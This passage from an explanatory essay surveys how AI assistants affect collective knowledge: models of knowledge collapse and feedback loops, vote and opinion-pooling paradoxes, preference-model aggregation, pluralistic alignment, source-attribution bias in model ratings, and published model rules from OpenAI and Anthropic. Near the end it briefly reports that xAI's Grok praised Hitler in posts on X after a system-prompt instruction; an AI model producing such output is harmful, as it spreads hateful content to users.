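Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this. They show that a steady supply of knowledge from AI prevents the community from ending up with no knowledge, but that more accurate personal advice still lowers the level of knowledge at which the community settles. The same happens in the example, where the farmers would have had a 95 per cent chance of being right about the general question with the extra contribution but without AI.

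The critics therefore have the stronger argument about collapse, at least for fields with strong professions or productive AI research. Their case against the learning externality itself is weaker, because an assistant that makes learning less worthwhile tends to reduce public knowledge unless something else replaces what people would have contributed. A developer who measured only whether each user made better decisions would see steady improvement whether or not public knowledge declined.

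### One source or many

Even if people keep learning, they may come to rely on the same source. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each person starts with some private evidence, then repeatedly moves towards an average of the opinions around them. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper examines how close their consensus comes to the average of all the original evidence, which is the best available estimate.

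Even without AI, a society's consensus can give a group's evidence the wrong weight, because people listen mostly to their own group. Suppose a majority makes up 60 per cent of the population and a minority 40 per cent. When they update their beliefs, members of the majority give their own group 90 per cent of the weight, and members of the minority give theirs 70 per cent. The minority's evidence then gets 25 per cent of the weight in the final consensus, when it should get 40 per cent.

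Adding an AI system that learns from people's opinions and tells everyone the result can make the consensus better or worse, depending on whose opinions it learns from. In each round, people give the system's output 30 per cent of the weight, and its new output is half its previous output and half what people currently think. If 90 per cent of its training weight falls on the majority, the minority's share of the consensus drops to about 16 per cent. If the developer weights the groups by their true size, the minority's share rises to about 34 per cent.

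The developer usually doesn't know who listens to whom, so weights that help in one population may do harm in another. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the system updates too quickly, no reasonable range of weights improves learning across all the populations they consider. This happens because the AI learns from opinions it has already influenced, so its own errors come back looking like independent evidence. Such a loop is already possible in practice. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of US news articles.

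Several local systems, each learning from people who know about a particular topic, avoid much of this problem because an error in one doesn't automatically spread to the rest. In the model, they always improve learning compared with having no AI, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Larger communities always help in the collapse model because they pool new evidence that people gathered for themselves, whereas the global AI also recycles its own earlier output.

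A shared source can do harm even without a feedback loop. Suppose 100 pharmacists want to know whether two drugs are safe together. If each consults a different source that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the sources make their mistakes independently, about ten pharmacists will get it wrong, and the others can correct them. If all 100 consult the same AI, also right 90 per cent of the time, each is served equally well, but there is a one in ten chance that they are all wrong and nobody notices.

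Some experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas better written and more enjoyable, but those stories resembled one another more. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite similar findings by Kosmyna and colleagues about essays that people wrote with ChatGPT.

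Similar stories don't necessarily mean similar beliefs, though, and agreement is welcome when the answer is well established, as with the shape of the Earth. Agreement is most dangerous when the answer is still unknown, as with the ten vaccine labs, or when everyone would repeat the same mistake. Marchal and colleagues warn that if most people rely on systems with overlapping data and similar objectives, whole societies may come to favour certain ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. This forecast is plausible, but so far there has been little direct measurement of what people believe.

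### Measuring what a society knows

Marchal and colleagues suggest several ways to study how AI systems affect people's knowledge. At the individual level, evaluators could use a rubric, a list of criteria for judging how an assistant behaves over a conversation. One criterion might be whether the assistant noticed a false or hidden assumption in the user's request and challenged it respectfully. This would help with the Flat Earth user, whose questions may contain many such assumptions. But a rubric like this can't detect the pharmacists' problem, because each conversation could get full marks while all 100 users received the same wrong answer.

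Before releasing a system, developers could study its effects on society by simulating a social network of AI agents that behave in different ways. Marchal and colleagues give the example of simulating an attempt to erase the evidence of a historical event, to see whether the network detects the attempt and how it restores the record. Simulations are quick and harm nobody, but their results depend on their assumptions. Zollman's result disappeared when Rosenstock and colleagues made the drugs a little less alike, so a simulation of millions of people and their assistants would need testing under a wide range of conditions before anyone relied on it.

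The remaining proposals are to follow users over a long period and to observe how a new system affects public stores of knowledge such as Wikipedia. Marchal and colleagues concede that the results of a long study may no longer apply by the time it ends, because AI changes so quickly.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also miss harms that affect both groups. If programmers ask chatbots instead of posting on Stack Overflow, a colleague who avoids chatbots loses those public answers too. Since both groups would lose the same knowledge, the comparison would show no effect.

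Researchers could get round this by comparing whole communities. Kallel and El Louadi propose studying companies and regions that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would record how often people in each place contribute something new to public resources before and after adoption. They would also distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop contributing altogether, since the loss of whole kinds of public contribution matters most for collapse. The design would still miss knowledge that had moved to private channels, unless companies shared their data. It would also measure only the short-term response, whereas collapse depends on what happens over generations.

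Marchal and colleagues call quantifying collective epistemic health an open problem. One difficulty is that such health has several components. In one society, 90 per cent of people might hold the correct view on a typical question, but their mistakes last for decades because they all trust one source. In another, only 80 per cent might be correct at any time, but people argue constantly and correct most errors within a year. Giving each society a single score would require weighing current accuracy against the ability to correct mistakes, and people who care equally about knowledge could disagree about how to do that, even with perfect data.

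## Can many people's epistemic goals be combined into one target?

People who disagree about how to score a society's knowledge might still agree to settle it by combining everyone's views. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that most technical discussion of alignment is about one person and one AI agent, although society needs systems that accommodate many people's views. A developer building such an assistant has to combine people's beliefs, such as how likely they think it is that a pesticide causes illness. The developer also has to combine their preferences about how to be informed, such as whether they want a short answer or one with caveats. Both are hard to combine, even when everyone is honest and reasons well.

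### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose an assistant states whatever most people believe. In a town worried about a pesticide, three groups of equal size hold these views:

| | The pesticide has reached the tap water | The pesticide causes illness | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

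Each group's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other when taken together. The assistant would tell one resident that the pesticide has reached the tap water, another that the pesticide causes illness, and a third that these claims aren't both true. Perhaps nobody would notice the contradiction, because the conversations are separate.

A group's majority views can contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts, where most judges may think a contract was valid and most may think the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable. In another of List and Pettit's examples, majorities of workers agree that a danger is serious, that a safety device would work and that they could bear giving up a pay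 rise to pay for it. But every worker rejects one of the three claims, so they unanimously oppose buying the device.

Other voting rules have the same problem. List and Pettit prove that when the questions include two claims and whether both are true, no rule for combining yes-or-no judgements can meet all of the following demands. The rule must work for any combination of views, as long as each person's views are consistent. It must count everyone equally and decide every claim in the same way, based only on people's views about that claim. The group's verdicts must be consistent, cover every question and include whatever follows from them.

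A developer can avoid this problem only by giving something up. The assistant could follow the majority on the two basic claims and deduce the rest. It would then tell residents that a pesticide that causes illness has reached their water, although two-thirds of them deny it. Residents might also disagree about which claims are basic, since someone who is sure the town is safe could reason backwards and doubt one of the other claims.

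Alternatively, the assistant could speak only when a large majority agrees. A majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistent verdicts on k questions. With three questions, the majority must be more than two-thirds, so the assistant would say nothing about the pesticide. With 100 questions, it must be more than 99 per cent.

The dilemma doesn't arise if people can be ordered along a single scale so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every claim. Discussion might produce such an ordering in a committee, but a developer can't count on it with millions of users.

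### Averaging what people believe

Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how confident people are, so a developer might combine probabilities instead. An opinion pooling rule turns several people's probabilities into one set. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares the main rules, of which averaging is the simplest.

Suppose the town has a calm group and a worried group of equal size. The calm group gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the pesticide has reached the water and 0.2 to the claim that it causes illness. The worried group gives each claim 0.8. Both groups regard the claims as independent, because the pesticide's location doesn't affect its toxicity. The calm group therefore gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to both claims being true, and the worried group gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

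The average is 0.5 for each claim and 0.34 for both together. If the claims were independent, the figure for both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so averaging has created a connection between them that neither group believes exists.

Now suppose a study proves that the pesticide causes illness. If the developer averages first and then accounts for the study, the probability that the pesticide is in the water rises to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. If each group accounts for the study first, neither changes its mind about the water, and the average stays at 0.5. The assistant's answer about the water therefore depends on whether the developer surveyed the town before or after the study came out. Dietrich and List warn that someone could exploit this by choosing when to release information.

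The figure of 0.68 could still be reasonable if the developer is averaging because they don't know which group is better informed. The study supports the worried group, which is some reason to trust that group about the water too. Whether 0.68 is a mistake depends on whether the developer wants to represent what the groups think or to estimate the truth from two sources of unknown quality.

Geometric pooling avoids both results in this example. The developer lists the four possible situations (both claims true, only the first true, only the second true, neither true). For each situation, the developer multiplies the two groups' probabilities and takes the square root of the product. The developer then rescales the four results to add up to 1. Here each situation gets 0.16 before rescaling and 0.25 afterwards. Each claim then has a probability of 0.5, and the probability that both are true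 is 0.25. The claim about the water stays at 0.5 after the study, whether the developer pools before or after it.

Geometric pooling always gives the same result whether people share a piece of news before or after pooling, but it doesn't always keep independent claims independent. Suppose both groups give each claim a probability of 0.5 and give 0.25 to both being true, but disagree about a detail that matters only if both are true, such as whether children or adults will fall ill first. One group gives "children" a probability of 0.9 in that case, and the other gives it 0.1. Once the developer includes this detail in the list of situations, geometric pooling lowers the probability that both claims are true from 0.25 to about 0.17, and the probability of each claim from 0.5 to about 0.44, even though the groups agreed on the original figures.

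A third rule, multiplicative pooling, leaves out the square root and suits people who have different evidence. If two chemists run separate tests and each raises their probability for a claim from 0.5 to 0.9, together they have stronger evidence than either has alone. Averaging leaves the probability at 0.9, while multiplying gives about 0.99. But if both chemists had read the same report instead, multiplying would count that report twice.

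Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, favour multiplying because the result then doesn't depend on the order in which someone consults sources. Take a reader who starts at 0.4 and reads one columnist who says 0.8 and another who says 0.2. A reader who averages after each column ends at 0.4 or 0.55, depending on whom they read first, while one who multiplies ends at 0.4 either way.

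| | Averaging | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the claims independent in the example of the calm and worried groups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps independent claims independent in every case | No | No | No |
| Gives the same result if everyone learns something before or after pooling | No | Yes | Only if the news is conclusive |
| Gives the same result if one person learns something before pooling or the group learns it afterwards | No | No | Yes |
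| Leaves probabilities alone if everyone agrees on all of them | Yes | Yes | No |

Dietrich and List conclude that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of following the evidence. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart show that, under restrictive conditions, geometric pooling matches what an ideal reasoner would conclude by treating other people's opinions as evidence, whereas averaging can do so only in trivial cases.

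Giving experts more weight on their own subjects doesn't fix the problems with averaging. Suppose Inuit hunters give a probability of 0.6 that a polar bear population is growing, 0.3 that it is stable and 0.1 that it is declining, while biologists give the same figures in reverse. If the hunters get 80 per cent of the weight on growth, the biologists get 80 per cent on decline, and both count equally on stability, the averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. These add up to 1.3, but the probabilities of the three outcomes must add up to 1.

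A developer could also use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) includes these imprecise probabilities in its survey of the options. In the town, an assistant could say that residents put the chance of pesticide in the water anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. That would be honest, but it wouldn't help much in deciding whether to drink the water.

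### What pooled ratings select

Developers already combine people's wishes about how an assistant should answer by training a preference model on many raters' judgments to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how this process treats disagreement among raters. Given unlimited data from raters comparing randomly chosen pairs of answers, a Bradley-Terry preference model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. This corresponds to a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival.

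Suppose people ask whether a herbal remedy works, and the assistant could give a short verdict, a verdict with caveats or a survey of different views. Suppose also that 55 per cent of raters rank the short verdict first, the verdict with caveats second and the survey last. The other 45 per cent rank the verdict with caveats first, the survey second and the short verdict last.

| Answer | Preferred to the short answer by | Preferred to the caveated answer by | Preferred to the survey by | Borda count |
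|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Caveated | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Survey | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The caveated answer wins, although most raters prefer the short answer to either alternative. If the developer leaves the survey out of the comparisons, the short answer wins by 55 to 45, even though no rater has changed their mind.

Training magnifies the difference. With all three answers, the preference model scores the caveated answer about 0.53 points above the short one. If both answers start out equally likely and β, which sets how strongly training favours high scores, is 10, training makes the caveated answer about 200 times as likely as the short one. Without the survey, it makes the short answer about seven times as likely as the caveated one.

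The caveated answer may well be the better choice, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 45 per cent of raters rank the short answer last. But it is harder to defend a method whose result depends on whether the developer happened to test a third answer that hardly anyone wanted.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that raters can gain by lying. In this example, raters who want the short answer could claim to prefer the survey to the caveated answer. If 36 of every 100 raters did this, the short answer would win.

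Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose reading about it is worth -1 point to each of 80 richer students and 20 points to each of 20 poorer ones. The information is worth 320 points overall, yet it loses by 80 votes to 20. A warning about kidney damage could lose in the same way if most users found it tedious and only a few needed it.

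Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people. They add that deferring to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

A developer can find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, using data from raters who had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead compared answers by the low end of their ranges, the best version favoured the harmful answer 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only 2 points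 lower. This works because answers that one set of raters would like and the other would hate get a wide range, and so a low score at the bottom of it. Using the low end therefore means choosing to avoid answers that divide raters, which is more appropriate for a recipe for explosives than for a warning that only a minority needs.

### Three ways to preserve disagreement

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose three ways for AI systems to represent disagreement instead of merging it into one score. Suppose someone asks whether schools should ban smartphones, and 60 per cent of the population want a complete ban, 30 per cent want a ban during lessons and 10 per cent want no ban.

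| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives all the reasonable answers | Every user reads the case for a complete ban, a ban during lessons and no ban |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully takes up a perspective that someone specifies | A user who asks for a libertarian's view might read the case against a ban |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as the population would | Of 100 users, about 60 read that schools should ban phones completely, 30 that they should ban them during lessons and 10 that they shouldn't ban them |

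(The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)

The three approaches suit different purposes. A parent on a school board may want the range of views, and a student preparing for a debate may want only one side. Matching the population is useful to a researcher testing a survey before paying people to answer it. It would be a strange way to give advice, since each user would get a single opinion picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that none of the three is desirable everywhere and that one model may be unable to satisfy them all.

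Wishes about how to be informed are harder to represent side by side than opinions about phones. One answer can describe three opinions, but it can't be both two lines long and full of caveats. Nor can an assistant both write the student's essay and leave the student to write it. Steerability is the natural choice here. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, counts personalisation for a single user as a form of it. But an assistant that lets each user steer it is close to one that follows the user's preferences, so it faces the same difficulty when the student asks in September to do all the drafting themselves and in November asks for a finished essay.

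### Measuring pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences makes models less representative. A model that has only learned to imitate text should give an opinion roughly as often as it appears in the training text, but preference training then pushes the model towards the answers that score best. They compared people's answers to survey questions with the answers several models gave before and after preference training. They measured the difference using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as the distributions diverge.

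On questions from international surveys, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of people in the United States rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after training, and for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance between Americans and Japanese people was 0.26, so both trained models were about twice as far from Americans as Japanese people were. These models are now old, so we can't infer from these results how far current models are from the public. In some settings the increase isn't a fault, because an assistant that gave the same person a different opinion each day would be less useful for most purposes.

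Newer work shows why steerability is hard to test. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) looks at organisations with different decision policies, and measures whether a model follows an organisation's way of reaching decisions as well as whether it reaches the right ones. In one domain, models with very different scores for process had similar accuracy, so an organisation that checked only the decisions couldn't have told which models had adopted its values. The same could happen if a user asked for answers that rely only on controlled trials. An assistant might reach the conclusions those trials support while drawing on other evidence, and the user would discover this only on a question where the other evidence conflicts with the trials.

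Sorensen and colleagues also describe benchmarks that score different aims separately. A multi-objective benchmark ranks one model above another only if the first does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. On *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more wrong ones, so neither would rank above the other. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can change how it balances the aims on request, for example by answering boldly for one user and cautiously for another.

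A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how much each member of a chosen group would value an answer, then combines the results with an explicit formula. One family of formulas is

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α))/n)^(1/(1−α))

where j is each person's score for the answer and α sets how much weight the worst-off people get. (At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric average.) Suppose three people score a short answer 9, 9 and 1, and a caveated answer 6, 6 and 5.

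| α | Short answer | Caveated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary average) | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 (the geometric average) | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Infinite (only the lowest score counts) | 1 | 5 |

This has an advantage over a Borda count, because anyone can see which formula the developer chose and argue for another. It also accounts for how much people care, which comparisons don't measure. But it assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, and people use rating scales differently. Choosing the value of α is also a moral decision that can't be derived from the jurors' scores.

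### Who decides what is reasonable?

An assistant that presents all reasonable answers needs a list of them. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest that developers could survey people, group the answers and keep those above some level of support. The case against any phone ban would stay in the assistant's answer if that level were 5 per cent, but not if it were 15 per cent.

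A generous threshold can also mislead readers. If an assistant lists a popular view with little evidence beside one with strong evidence, they may think the evidence is evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they cite other research showing that the models of the time struggled to do this. Popular support and certainty need separate labels, since "40 per cent of people think so" and "there is a 40 per cent chance that this is true" are different claims.

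Steerability also needs limits, because someone has to decide which perspectives a user may ask for. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, and admit that the selection may be subjective or arbitrary. Their best defence is that an assistant with no stated limits still has limits from its training, which nobody has had to justify. Writing the limits down at least lets critics see and challenge them.

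### What happens to minority views

Marchal and colleagues call these problems "far from solved" and report a concern that pluralist methods could silence minority views once AI systems mediate much of what people learn. For example, suppose 5 per cent of people hold a view and the assistant leaves out anything with less than 10 per cent support. Someone who discussed the subject with 20 people chosen at random would on average meet one who held the view, but would never hear of it from the assistant, however often they asked.

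Lower thresholds help, but they make answers longer and let in more bad ideas. Sorensen and colleagues suggest another remedy for their juries, which is to give extra seats to the people a decision affects most. In their example, some users of an online community face more harassment than others, and a jury with more of those users could guide moderation. For the polar bear question, a jury might include far more people from Nunavut than their share of Canada's population. This is a reasonable correction, but the developer has to decide who is affected and how many seats they get.

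Asking a model for a minority's perspective by name is risky because the answer may hide differences within the group. "The Inuit view" of polar bears, for example, may leave out the differences between a hunter, a biologist who grew up in Arviat and a parent worried about bears near the school. Marchal and colleagues mention that several AI agents could represent different knowledge systems and work together. Feng and colleagues built a similar system, in which models for particular communities contribute to an answer. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), that system needs a further model to merge the contributions into one summary. The paper instead trains a single small model to give a range of views by itself. Either way, a model selects which parts of a minority's view to include, so members of that minority would need to check the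 result.

### Should popularity count on factual questions?

If 2 per cent of a population believed that the Earth was flat, an assistant that matched the population's answers would tell about 2 of every 100 users that it was. That would suit a simulated opinion poll but almost nothing else. Those users would do better with an assistant that presented all reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, and because the shape of the Earth has a correct answer, the assistant wouldn't have to offer a range.

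However, their definition of "correct" is too broad. It includes answers that someone can conclusively verify, but also answers that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. People from many backgrounds have shared mistaken beliefs about medicine and the natural world for centuries. For factual questions, it would be better to drop the second criterion and treat agreement as one kind of evidence.

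The strength of that evidence depends on where people got their beliefs. When residents of Flint separately noticed that their water smelled of sewage, each report added evidence. If 1,000 people repeat a claim from one article, they add very little to the evidence in the article. The same is true if they got the claim from an assistant, and a developer who polled them would mostly be measuring the assistant's influence.

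Agreement between people who usually disagree is more informative than agreement among like-minded people, because they are less likely to share sources and loyalties. Sorensen and colleagues cite Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X) that relies on this kind of agreement to moderate misinformation. This approach can still fail when both sides share a mistake, or when one side prevents agreement by rejecting an established fact for political reasons.

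It is more reasonable to let popularity decide how an assistant explains the facts than what the facts are. A poll can measure how many people want the astronomy after every flat-Earth claim and how many want it once at the end, but it can't show whether the Earth is flat. The developer still needs a rule for choosing a default from the results, and people whose preference would win under one rule have a reason to oppose the others.

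## The case for agreeing on a procedure, and who decides now

Suppose 55 per cent of users want an assistant to give the astronomy after every Flat Earth claim, and 45 per cent want it once, at the end. Whichever the developer chooses, some users won't get what they want. Those users may still accept the result if they had a say in choosing the rule and can reopen the question later, just as a defendant who thinks a verdict is wrong may accept the court's authority because he can appeal. Those who propose an agreed procedure as the target hope that people will see an assistant's epistemic standards the same way. People who can't agree on what an assistant should aim at may still agree on who sets its standards, how others can challenge them and how they can change.

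Marchal and colleagues call this procedural consensus and suggest it as a minimum. They want AI systems that handle knowledge to be transparent, socially accountable, open to revision and decentralised. For example, an assistant might have a rule to give the evidence against a debunked theory once, then stop if asked. The rule is transparent if users can read it, accountable if the developer must answer to people outside the company when it works badly, and open to revision if there is a known way to change it. Decentralisation means that no single company owns the only assistant or the only store of evidence that assistants draw on.

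They also want the public to help set the standards, through deliberation that includes experts, educators and community representatives. Participants might decide, for example, how much factual error to tolerate from a system that works unsupervised in medicine or law. In effect, this would set how sure an assistant must be before it answers, which neither truth nor rationality could settle.

### A floor, a default and the Flat Earth

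In the layered proposal from Marchal and colleagues, the Flat Earth request doesn't fall under the floor, which covers harms such as incitement to violence and clear and immediate risks to public health. The assistant would therefore add the astronomy by default, as "essential context", while leaving the user in control. They also suggest visual markers to distinguish claims backed by peer-reviewed consensus from claims drawn from blogs. A small label beside each claim would interrupt the account less than a paragraph of astronomy would.

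If the user then asks the assistant to leave the astronomy out, the proposal seems to support both complying and refusing. It gives the user control, which suggests dropping the astronomy, but it also treats that context as essential, which suggests keeping it. The procedural view doesn't settle which choice is right, but it does require the developer to publish the choice, so that a teacher whose pupils keep quoting the uncorrected version knows which rule to complain about and to whom.

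The floor also needs interpreting. Suppose that during a measles outbreak, a parent asks for a non-judgemental account of the theory that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. The answer might lead the parent to cancel next week's vaccination appointment. One official might call that a clear and immediate risk to public health, while another might say that the risk comes from the parent's decision and not from reading the answer. The wording allows both interpretations, so a great deal depends on who applies it.

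### Platonic and Liberal constitutions

Michele Loi, of the University of Milan, argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that AI systems need an epistemic constitution, meaning a set of explicit norms for weighing evidence, treating sources and expressing uncertainty. People could inspect and dispute these norms, which would govern how a system reaches its conclusions without fixing the conclusions themselves.

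Loi's main example is how models respond when they are told who made an argument. Between December 2025 and January 2026 he ran 26 test conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated the strength of a policy argument from 0 to 1. The text stayed the same, but the supposed source changed. In two of these conversations, Sonnet 4 responded in opposite ways to an unexpected source. It gave 0.65 to an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt, but lowered the score to 0.60 when the argument supposedly came from Saskia Esken, co-chair of the centre-left SPD, because it didn't fit her party's usual position. It raised its score for an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the supposed source was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his support suggested that the economic problem must be severe.

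In eight of the conversations the ratings didn't move at all. The model also saw every version in the same conversation, so its earlier ratings may have influenced later ones. Loi therefore registered a larger study in advance and requested each rating separately, collecting 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings for two arguments about AI policy:

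| | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | 0.28 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | −0.02 |

The effect of the source must depend on the argument's content. If the model rated every argument from College Republicans higher by a fixed amount, the difference would be the same in both rows, and it isn't. The national-security argument isn't just weaker either, because its two ratings aren't both low.

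Loi suspects that the model scores the argument itself lower because an anti-war group seems unlikely to have made it. The written evaluations he examined support this, but the study can't separate this effect from others, because the organisations also differ in expertise and in how well known they are. For GPT-4o, the effect of the source hardly varied with the text.

Assistants mostly handle claims they can't check, so the source of a claim is part of the evidence. In the documentary *Behind the Curve* (2018), Flat Earthers report that their own gyroscope drifted by 15 degrees an hour, as it should on a rotating planet. Their report is stronger evidence than the same report from a science teacher, because they had hoped for the opposite result. The obvious remedy, making models ignore sources, would discard this evidence. It works for a mathematical proof, which is valid whoever wrote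 it. Loi calls this approach Platonic because it assumes that designers already know the correct standard of reasoning and can certify whether a system meets it.

Loi prefers a "Liberal" constitution, meaning one that protects pluralism, not one tied to party politics. It accepts a norm only if no one who wants a cooperative, self-correcting environment for inquiry could reasonably reject it. From this he derives eight principles, which require a system, among other things, to show where its claims come from, represent disagreement fairly, and revise its views in response to reasons but not to mere pressure. The system should also judge separately whether an argument is good, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really said it. A model could then doubt that Esken had defended the debt limit and still give the argument 0.65.

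A Platonic designer could reply by adding rules about sources, such as extra credit for people who argue against their own side. Loi accepts that a sophisticated Platonic design might try this, but thinks the rules would never be complete. Disagreeing with their party might end one politician's career and get another a television slot, so the same rule would give too little credit in the first case and too much in the second.

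He is probably right about that, but relying on judgement also has a drawback. He accepts that two systems with the same Liberal norms may reach different verdicts. A user who receives the harsher one will find it hard to show that the system broke any rule. The more a constitution leaves to judgement, the less basis anyone has for contesting a verdict, and giving people that basis was a large part of the reason for writing one.

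### What the companies have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed rules for their models, but they balance rules and judgement differently. Both companies have revised their documents since Clark and colleagues compared them in early 2025. The table compares OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) with the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
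|---|---|---|
| Truth | Factual answers should follow the best evidence, unless someone with the authority to do so explicitly asks for something else | Claude should basically never lie when speaking for itself, even to be kind, though a persuasive essay or role-play that a user requests doesn't count as lying |
| Contested topics | Describe significant views fairly and take no stance on most moral questions | Give balanced information and don't volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but state clear evidence plainly |
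| User autonomy | Follow the user's instructions and don't steer their conclusions | Respect the user's choices, but avoid kinds of reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| Effects on society | Set fixed limits, but don't have models pursue society's good on their own initiative | Have Claude weigh harm to public debate and independent thinking along with other harms |
| What yields in a conflict | Defaults yield to instructions, and instructions yield to fixed limits | Helpfulness generally yields to ethics, and ethics to safety |

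Both companies use the shape of the Earth as an example of a factual question with a clear answer. OpenAI adds that a model may explain that a theory has no evidence but shouldn't condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which a Flat Earth user's questions may well contain.

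OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top level. Truthfulness and objectivity are lower down, among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that requiring users to ask for a different factual stance keeps the change visible. A user who tells ChatGPT to leave out the astronomy should therefore get an uninterrupted account of flat-Earth beliefs. Anthropic's rules would probably allow one too, since Claude can explain what believers think without endorsing it. The companies differ more over a user who tells the assistant to insist, as a sincere answer, that the Earth is flat. Under OpenAI's rules, that instruction can override a default, whereas Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute limit.

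They also treat the student's essay differently. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If the standing note "Make me do my own drafting" and the message "Just write it" are both user instructions, the student gets the essay. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether a person would endorse relying on it in this way. Claude might then remind the student of the earlier request, but this approach depends more on how the model interprets the situation.

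OpenAI defends its reliance on explicit rules by arguing that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions. The company also says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously, and that an assistant's job is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It argues that if models did pursue that goal autonomously, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

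This is a good reason to stop models from acting on private theories of the public good, but it doesn't make the rules neutral. For example, OpenAI tells models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted it is and how much evidence supports it. These two standards conflict when a popular theory has little evidence, and OpenAI doesn't say which should count for more. It also lets businesses that build on its models choose a viewpoint. In one example, a business has the assistant argue against affirmative action, and the person asking may not know about the instruction. So the control that OpenAI declines to use doesn't always go to the user. OpenAI does promise that in ChatGPT it will never deliberately use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity.

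Google and xAI have published less comprehensive rules. Under Google's guidance, its Gemini app should give several points of view on divisive topics unless the user requests a particular one. In 2025 xAI published the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, including one not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. That July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI removed the line. The company then blamed instructions other than the published ones, in outdated code, which had told Grok not to worry about offending people.

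Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, collected responses from 16 models, and used language models to judge whether the responses followed the rules. GPT-4.1, which is no longer available in ChatGPT, scored 79 per cent on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully match its rules, which usually describe how it hopes they will behave within three months.

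OpenAI does fairly well on two of Marchal and colleagues' conditions, transparency and openness to revision. It puts the document in the public domain, keeps a public record of changes and has released tests of how well its models comply. It does much worse on accountability and decentralisation. Anyone at the company can propose a change, but the people who approve the final text also work there. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but outsiders can't force it to make any.

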